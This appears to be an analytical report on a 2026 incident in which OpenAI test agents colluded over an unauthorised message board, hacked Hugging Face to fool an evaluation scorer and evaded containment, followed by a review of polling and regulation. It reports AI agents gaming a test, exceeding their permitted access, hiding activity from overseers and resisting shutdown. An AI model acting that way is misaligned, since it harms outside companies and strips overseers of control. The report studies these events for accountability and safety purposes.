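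The post gave few details, and other AI executives soon asked for more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. On 5 August its staff said at Black Hat, a security conference, that the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May.

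Two longer accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, which it summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigators also corrected the July account. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer lacked the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did not improve their scores.

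METR and Redwood had good evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI limited their work to what the agents did in connection with the attack, and to the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment and could read about 1,300 transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete objected that OpenAI had not let them examine what he considered the most worrying event, the agents' later takeover of a cluster of OpenAI's research servers.

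On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. The employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took every safety concern seriously but needed to improve faster, according to a Chinese summary of the article, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

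In August OpenAI had explained its slow response partly as a failure of communication. One team had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July had not understood its significance. The emails suggest that the failure also involved senior executives, who had heard a general warning about monitoring, but they do not show that those executives knew what the agents were doing.

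### The case that OpenAI lost control

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, he asks what people should expect from much more powerful models if a developer cannot contain this one. He treats the failure as a sign of wider risk that extends to future AI.

The best evidence for this view is what the agents wrote while they worked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that their reasoning often acknowledged that hacking real companies was not part of the assignment, and that most continued anyway. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then argued for continuing because its peers were doing it. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some agents refused to take part. A model's written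 reasoning may not reveal what drove its behaviour, but these notes make it hard to explain the attack as a simple mistake about where the test ended.

OpenAI's investigation also found a plausible mechanism in reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training by a method that the trainers did not intend. During a training run that helped produce the main model, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training rewarded them. Other developers train models in similar ways, so they have some reason to expect similar behaviour. There was evidence of it before July. The Decoder describes a METR report from May, which drew on internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

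This reading leaves out how much protection OpenAI had removed. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted security staff over a day before the break-in, though this does not show what its July tools would have caught.

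A hundredfold reduction in the chance that an agent attacks may still be too small when a company runs thousands of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one unprotected agent in ten would attack an outside system, and that ordinary protections reduce this to one in a thousand. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance of at least one attack would still be about 70%. The OpenAI agents were also not independent, and after one found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

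The claim about future models has less evidence to support it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity, and the unreleased model, which OpenAI described as more capable but comparable in scale, accounted for most of the rest. Greater capability might explain the difference, but so might different training or a larger number of agents running on the unreleased model. According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts thought the models might already have passed the threshold at which OpenAI's policy called for a pause in development. If so, the incident would be a warning about existing models, which one case can support more easily than a prediction about their successors.

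### The case that the test was badly isolated

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the idea that anything had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, thought OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the test particularly well. Joshua Saxe, who runs a security start-up, suggested OpenAI should have cut the test off from the outside world completely. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants, said the plants often isolate their critical systems this way.

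These experts can explain why the agents reached a real company. They can also explain part of the agents' persistence as a response to the test. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the test had let agents report that a task was impossible, many might have stopped.

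But the agents were not assigned to break into Hugging Face, and Hobbhahn told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Woodward was also speaking before the August findings, when the agents still appeared to have only gone to fetch the answers. Their efforts to fool the scorer are harder to reconcile with the claim that they did as they were asked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded it had failed at alignment as much as at security.

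Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the agents' prompt. Without it, readers can't tell how far the agents departed from their instructions. If the prompt prohibited attacks on outside systems, Woodward's description is wrong. If it only told the agents to find a solution, his description is easier to defend, though most people would expect a human tester to know without being told that outside systems were off limits.

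A defender of this reading could reply that the agents' aims hardly matter if the agents cannot reach anyone. That is a good argument about laboratory tests, but it applies much less to the agents that companies sell, since customers want them to use the internet. Saxe also argued against relying too much on the fault in this one test. He said that security researchers had run similar tests for years, but the models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to reach real systems.

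### The case that managers made avoidable choices

For Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, the incident was a series of ordinary safety failures by a company. They propose the term "AI model hazards" for such failures and want investigators to start with managers' decisions, not the model's behaviour. Their best evidence is a list of occasions, taken mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures, when the company could have stopped:

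| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity in the research environment | Staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken over an internal service | Made partial repairs and restarted the tests |
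| 19–20 July | A further alert, then evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | Began stopping tests, but shut down the research models only on 23 July |
| 29 July | One copy of a model was still running | Found it 64 days after the first sign of trouble |

The list explains why nobody intervened for so long, which the agents' behaviour cannot. The September emails fit this explanation well. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument, that OpenAI chose the system, the conditions of the test and its objectives, and chose to leave the safeguards off. In an interview summarised by the AI Now Institute, where she works, Khlaaf says more bluntly that talk of autonomy is "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

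Some of these critics go too far. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. Yet OpenAI repaired the affected service in early July, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. This is some evidence that they were hard to control, although it does not show that they could have survived a complete shutdown. Nguyen and colleagues also link the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but METR and Redwood counted them in the second week of July, so OpenAI staff may have seen something much smaller in June.

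*There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) argues that the agents in OpenAI's incidents did not appear to be under any restriction. This conflicts with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case. According to OpenAI, the test gave the agents no direct internet access, a restriction that proved inadequate when they exploited unknown flaws to get that access.

Blaming management also gives other developers little technical guidance. As Nguyen and colleagues say, humans made every decision that shaped these models. Humans also wrote the software in Uber's test car, but engineers still needed to know that it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Even a developer with better managers than OpenAI's would want to know whether its own training rewards the same kind of cheating.

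### Whether one explanation rules out the others

Any one of three changes would probably have prevented the break-in. If OpenAI had physically disconnected the test, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped when a task looked impossible, the weak isolation would not have mattered that week. If managers had halted the work in May or June, neither the agents' persistence nor the weak isolation would have led to the break-in. All three explanations can therefore be true, just as the NTSB could find fault with an operator, a company and a state over a single death.

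Casey Newton of Platformer disagreed with people who treated the incident as a choice between blaming the company and fearing the model. He wrote that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even if the models are partly outside their control. In its August account, OpenAI blamed misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards and a slow response to early signs. The account was least complete on the slow response, which OpenAI said it was still reviewing.

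Combining the accounts cannot settle the disagreements over whether the agents did what OpenAI had asked and whether developers' existing methods can control agents like these. The prompt would help to answer the first question. To answer the second, researchers could give the same agents impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, with the usual safeguards on, and count how often they try to get out. OpenAI has built a similar test, but its results would be more convincing if outsiders ran it and included other developers' agents.

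### Who said "rogue", and what they wanted done

OpenAI called the event a "security incident" in the title of its first announcement, which did not contain the word "rogue". Hugging Face had used the term "security incident" five days earlier. The term fits the remedies both companies proposed at first, which were to repair the flaws, isolate tests better and give defenders access to capable models.

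The next day's headlines instead used the word "rogue". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it a "significant security incident"; "rogue" was the outlet's paraphrase. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, wrote that the models had "escaped" and asked whether the incident would finally lead to safety regulation. By 4 August, The Week was asking in the headline of *Rogue AI* (2026) whether people had lost control.

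Politicians used the same vocabulary. When Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague, he said the model had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails," according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Describing the model as having escaped makes a kill switch seem like an obvious remedy.

Critics of the word "rogue" thought it protected OpenAI. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the word moved the blame from the experiment to the model. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, wrote of "so-called rogue agents" and argued that the company should expect heavy damages in court. Their concern is reasonable, but journalists did more than OpenAI to spread the term, and Lieu used it to support new duties for AI companies. The criticism applies better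 to "misaligned", which OpenAI did use in August and which describes the agents without mentioning who trained them.

Some critics of OpenAI did accept the word "rogue". Sherman (2026) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the models had "gone rogue", but his article, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, was about American reliance on Chinese technology. Hobbhahn accepted the word only for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals.

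The word "cheating" came from OpenAI, which wrote on 21 July that the model had looked for information to "cheat the evaluation". The term makes the attack sound like an extreme case of a familiar training problem, which supports OpenAI's plan to reward models for stopping safely or reporting a broken task. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejected both "cheating" and "hacking" because he thought they exaggerated the agents' powers. His objection to "hacking" is hard to accept, because the word ordinarily describes breaking into a company's servers, whether a person or a program does it.

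Alex Bores, a New York legislator, called the incident a "crime" and said that the law should not have left OpenAI free to decide whether to disclose it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, likewise objected in Fortune (2026) that the public knew of the attack only because the two companies had chosen to disclose it. Both thought the most urgent failure was in the reporting rules, whatever the reason for the attack.

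### The fight over open-weight models

A few lines in Hugging Face's first notice brought open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, into the dispute. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their requests were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, which also let them keep the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own machines.

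The incident coincided with an American policy debate over whether to restrict open AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) cites a report from 20 July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of others announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyberdefence. Nvidia argued that defenders lose time when they cannot run and adapt an advanced model themselves.

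AI safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. They thought open-weight models were three to six months behind the ones that had carried out the attack. Users can sometimes strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) describes the risk to hospitals, utilities and banks as more capable systems become available. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which had neither signed the letter nor joined the alliance, said he did not support a ban on open-weight models. He wanted the government to test every model, open or closed, above a certain capability level before release.

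The incident is weaker evidence for each side's position than that side claimed. Perrigo writes that Hugging Face could detect the attack only with the Chinese model, but the company's notice says that its own monitoring found the attack and that it then used the model, GLM-5.2, to analyse it. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commercial providers can help by approving trusted defenders before an attack, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after this one. Even with that approval, Hugging Face would have had to send the data off its own machines to use a commercial provider's model.

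The safety advocates were worried about open-weight models because of an attack by closed ones, but the case does illustrate how hard it is to recall a model. OpenAI could disable its unreleased model because it controlled every copy, and it still took until 29 July to find the last one running. By September there was an example closer to the advocates' concern. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents.

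Others thought both sides were arguing about the wrong policy. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called attempts at control futile because the biggest companies' models were not the only ones with these abilities, and he urged governments to concentrate on defence. In Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, the consumer group's AI policy director said the new alliance was no substitute for government action.

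### Similar incidents at other companies

Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Google disclosed similar ones, and Meta reported one. On 16 September, OpenAI announced six more incidents of various kinds (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By the end of that month it had more than ten, according to 杨.

These cases make it less likely that the cause was peculiar to OpenAI, which supports those who saw a loss of control. Anthropic blamed most of its own later cases on "persistence", and OpenAI had already named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns behind the Hugging Face attack. Two competitors had therefore found much the same fault in models they had trained separately. Some of Anthropic's examples, such as the visa applications, also had nothing to do with hacking. Gemini's case was less alarming than OpenAI's because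 Gemini stopped when it identified its targets as real companies, while most of OpenAI's agents kept going after writing that they were outside their task.

The security experts can point to the test conditions, since Gemini's break-ins and some other developers' cases stemmed from the same problems at one testing firm, Irregular. Better isolation might have prevented those cases. But models from several companies used the access that poor isolation gave them, so the models' behaviour also needs explaining.

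The comparison between companies gives critics of OpenAI's management mixed support. OpenAI had the most incidents, including some that experts considered the most troubling, but the count may partly reflect how hard it searched for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed the company for poor security and for careless training that made its models prone to such behaviour, but said its competitors were not much better. If he is right, replacing OpenAI's managers would not be enough, because other companies face the same pressure to release models quickly.

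The later cases best support a lesson about agents that developers have trained to keep trying at hard tasks and that can reach the internet. The lesson applies beyond one company but not to all AI, and accepting it does not require believing that the agents rebelled. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" because it unhelpfully treats software like a person, but takes the repeated failures of containment seriously. Furze agrees that none of the agents was "a rogue AI" and finds that more worrying, because agents that were only pursuing a goal had still broken into other people's systems.

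## Public opinion and regulation after the incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents from several companies had got into outside systems, and large majorities of Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% were already very or somewhat concerned about AI in March, four months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A high figure in September is therefore weak evidence that the incidents changed anyone's mind. Few pollsters asked the same question in the same words before and after 21 July, which would give better evidence.

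### Polls that ended before the disclosure

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a useful baseline because the centre finished its interviews two days before OpenAI's disclosure. It surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 41.9% in the first wave to 39.5% in the second. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%. Neither change was statistically significant. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area, however, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, so the survey could detect a large shift.

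The 95% interval for the change in negative views ran from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so the results of a similar survey could easily move by two or three points after July even if the incidents had no effect.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In its latest survey, of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited. Pew published the figure in August but interviewed people between 22 and 28 June. The share rose from 38% to 52% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has barely moved since. Sydney's threats came between those two surveys, but so did the rapid spread of ChatGPT, and people's experience of a new product may have affected them more than news of a failure.

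Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%. This result is even easier to misread, because Gallup published it in September, amid the news about rogue agents, but held the interviews on 4–11 May, ten weeks before OpenAI's disclosure (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The rise also mostly reversed an earlier improvement, from 40% in 2023.

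### Questions asked on both sides of 21 July

The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked about AI's pace and ethics around the end of May, and YouGov (2026) reports answers on the same points from the week of the disclosure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. It has the same title as the March poll and repeats a question about people's daily lives.

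| Pollster | Question | Before 21 July | After 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 65% too quickly (29 May–1 June, 1,604 adults) | 63% too quickly (25–27 July, 1,559 adults) |
| The Economist/YouGov | Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 75% no (same poll) | 73% no (same poll) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm (19–23 March, 1,397 adults) | 53% more harm (published 30 September) |

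All three figures fell by two points, which sampling error could easily explain. For the question about pace, the two polls had margins of error of 3.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is:

√(3.5² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.8 points

The true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so a large jump in alarm during the first week is unlikely, but a small rise is possible.

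The first week may also have been too early to detect a change in opinion, since most people in Engagious's August focus groups had still not heard of the break-in. YouGov's respondents belong to a panel that anyone can join, and Roser excluded such polls from his comparison because they can be very biased. That matters less when measuring change, because a bias that stays the same from one poll to the next largely cancels out.

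The Quinnipiac comparison is stronger. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, and by the end of September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed break-ins. Yet the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good had hardly changed since March. The large rise came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

But Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives. Someone can fear that an AI agent will attack a power grid and still expect AI to help with the shopping, so the flat result can't show that concern about agents also stayed flat.

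There are some signs that concern about AI had risen by September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Ipsos began asking in March. That increase is within the margin of error for comparing two polls of this size, and the August poll was also taken after the disclosure. The clearest claim that opinion moved is the headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which describes a poll from 18–21 September.

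The Hugging Face break-in was only one of several possible causes of any shift in public opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development. A September poll can't separate the effect of an incident from that of a chief executive's warning about it.

Small differences in the answers a poll offers can also make opinion appear to change. In another poll from 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 63% in July. Everyone in the early May results gave an opinion about the pace, while 12% of people in the late May poll answered "don't know". Without the "don't know" answers, the late May figure rises from 65% to 74%, and the July figure rises to 71%, the same as in early May.

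Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also report that 64% of people were concerned, based on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. They give no earlier AP-NORC result, so the figure cannot show whether concern had changed.

### Fear for human survival

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a YouGov survey from March, only 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. This difference does not show that the incidents nearly doubled the fear of extinction, because the two organisations asked different questions and find their respondents in different ways. YouGov asked about any technology and about something that *will* happen, while Quinnipiac asked about AI and something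 that *could potentially* happen, which is much easier to agree with.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has a better comparison, though over a longer period. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Many things besides the incidents could have produced that split over three years, and YouGov had already found the worry growing in 2025. Still, if the incidents alone had greatly increased this fear, it would probably have risen among conservatives too, since both groups saw news of the same break-ins.

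Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing harm. Humans came first, by 52% to 33%. This counts against the idea that the break-ins persuaded the public that AI is slipping out of control, because the agents had acted without anyone telling them to attack. But a third of Americans chose the agents, and there is no earlier result to show whether that share had grown. People can also have both fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted development slowed but not stopped. In May, CBS News (2026) had found that most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a different worry.

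People can also believe in a danger without wanting politicians to deal with it first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is a weaker test of priority because respondents could call everything on the list important. Repeating Jain's question would better show whether the incidents had made AI a political priority.

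Most Americans wanted more AI regulation before the incidents. In March, Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in September 86% supported compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Public support alone was not enough to produce a law, since Congress did not pass one in the spring.

### Investigations of OpenAI and other developers

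State officials acted first. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 4 August, two weeks after the disclosure, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in, in particular the notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Such a request imposes no penalty, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving it can expect trouble in court. It was a sensible first step, because most of what the public knew about the case had come from OpenAI.

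The Senate's inquiry began after OpenAI published its own investigation. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the incident. A company does not have to answer a senator's questions unless a committee backs them with a subpoena. The states and Hawley both focused on one company's conduct, and both named the break-in, which clearly prompted them to act.

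On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) both discuss the investigation alongside the companies' disclosures about agents that had hacked external websites. The FTC declined to comment further, so its motives are uncertain.

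Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), citing CBS News and ABC News, reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer and is looking for unfair or deceptive acts. If the investigation began in June, it started before the public knew of any break-in. Consumer law also doesn't fit the Hugging Face case well, because the victim was another company. But an FTC investigation can lead to civil penalties, so it is a greater threat to the companies than a senator's questions.

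In Europe, the AI Office's inquiry is based on the AI Act, which legislators passed in 2024. The Office's enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, on a date fixed when the Act was passed. The incident gave the Office an early occasion to use those powers. The Act is binding and allows fines, but a break-in that does little damage may not count as a "serious incident".

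### The White House accord and the October guidance

The day before the FTC's announcement, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not just future systems. The accord's commitments are voluntary, and Ruberry (2026) accurately calls it self-regulatory in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

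The commitments had no deadlines until December. Reuters reported that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they might be expected to check.

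These remedies assume that the fault lay with the company, and they apply that view to six companies at once. An auditor could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, and might also have found the weak isolation. An audit of management would do less about training that rewards cheating. The incidents plausibly contributed to the accord, which came a couple of months later, but the executives' own calls for a slowdown and the approaching midterm elections could also explain its timing.

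The federal guidance that followed in October comes closer to the systemic reading. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it for AI developers in general. It distinguishes a "control incident" from a cyber incident, which threatens a computer system or the data on it. A control incident concerns whether people still control an AI system, so it can happen without any break-in.

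The 2026 cases show why "cyber incident" and "loss of control" should be separate terms. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyber incident for Hugging Face and a loss of control for OpenAI. Claude acted outside its task when it submitted visa applications on a real government website, but it used a public form, so a security team looking for intruders would have had little to find. Conversely, if a criminal tells a model to steal a company's files and it does, the company has suffered a cyber incident, but the model has done what its user wanted.

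This distinction should help investigators recognise a pattern, because it lets them group cases by the AI's behaviour rather than the damage. The guidance's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide can ignore it. The guidance is closer in subject to the incidents than the accord is, although officials had been thinking about loss of control before July.

| Measure | What it addresses | Binding? | Evidence of a link to the incidents |
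|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general (August) | One company | A request, with legal risk for destroying evidence | Strong: names the Hugging Face break-in |
| Senate questions (September) | One company | No, without a subpoena | Strong: followed OpenAI's report on the break-in |
| FTC investigation (confirmed in September) | Several companies | Can lead to formal demands and penalties | Moderate: press reports connect them, but the FTC has not |
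| EU AI Office inquiry | Compliance by developers of general-purpose models | Yes, under the AI Act | The powers predate the incidents |
| White House accord (September, with dates set in December) | Management at six companies | No | Weak: mostly timing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (October) | AI systems generally | No | Moderate: the subject matches |

None of the measures in the table deals with an individual technical fault. Companies had mostly repaired those faults themselves, and officials seem not to have considered the matter closed. But the measures most clearly linked to the break-in concern only OpenAI, and the broadest measure, the guidance, is not binding.

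### Companies that slowed down

Some of the strongest calls for restraint came from the AI companies themselves. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that otherwise, within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model at the end of the month over safety concerns. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

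The public mostly sided with Amodei. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

On 30 November, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which is direct evidence against attributing it to the Hugging Face break-in or to Anthropic's own cases. The incidents may still have contributed, because a company under investigation has a reason not to connect its decisions to its failures, and because the incidents may have made a delay easier to justify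 to staff and investors, but this is a guess.

Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic separately stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. That restriction addresses misuse by people, the danger that more Americans had named in Quinnipiac's poll, but it would not have stopped an agent from escaping an internal test.

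### How the warning-shot predictions have fared

Thomas Birkland predicts that explanations and remedies multiply in the first stage of a response, and that politicians discard most of the options in the second. Less than five months after the disclosure, the record supports his prediction about the first stage. Officials and companies have proposed kill switches, auditors, limits on open models, new reporting rules and a slower pace of development. There is little sign yet of the second stage.

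John Kingdon's prediction that new rules would come from old proposals also looks right so far. In 2024, for example, California's legislature had already passed a bill requiring outside audits, which the governor vetoed. The concept of a control incident may be an exception, though researchers had worried about loss of control long before there was federal guidance on it.

Paul Christiano expected smaller failures to recur and most people to come to see a serious problem. Both have happened, with failures at several companies, but most people already saw a serious problem in March, so there is little evidence that the failures were the reason. The evidence better supports Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that disagreement would continue. After the break-in, people disagreed about what had gone wrong, and the president and the head of a leading AI company drew opposite conclusions about whether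 to slow down.

Rob Bensinger feared that a shock would mainly restrain the careful developers. The voluntary measures carry that risk because companies can decline them, and Anthropic's delay did not stop its rivals from training their own models. But the FTC and the AI Office can act against companies that would not restrain themselves, and neither has finished its work. It is also too early to test Anthony Downs's prediction that attention will fade, because new incidents kept AI in the news throughout the autumn.

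Nobody has yet tested Holly Elmore's claim that an incident affects people more if they already understand the danger. The polls taken before and after 21 July used different respondents each time, so they can't show who changed their mind. Annenberg could come closest to testing the claim by surveying again the 1,241 people who took part in both of its earlier waves. It recorded how much each of them had heard about AI before the disclosure, which is a rough guide to who already knew the arguments.
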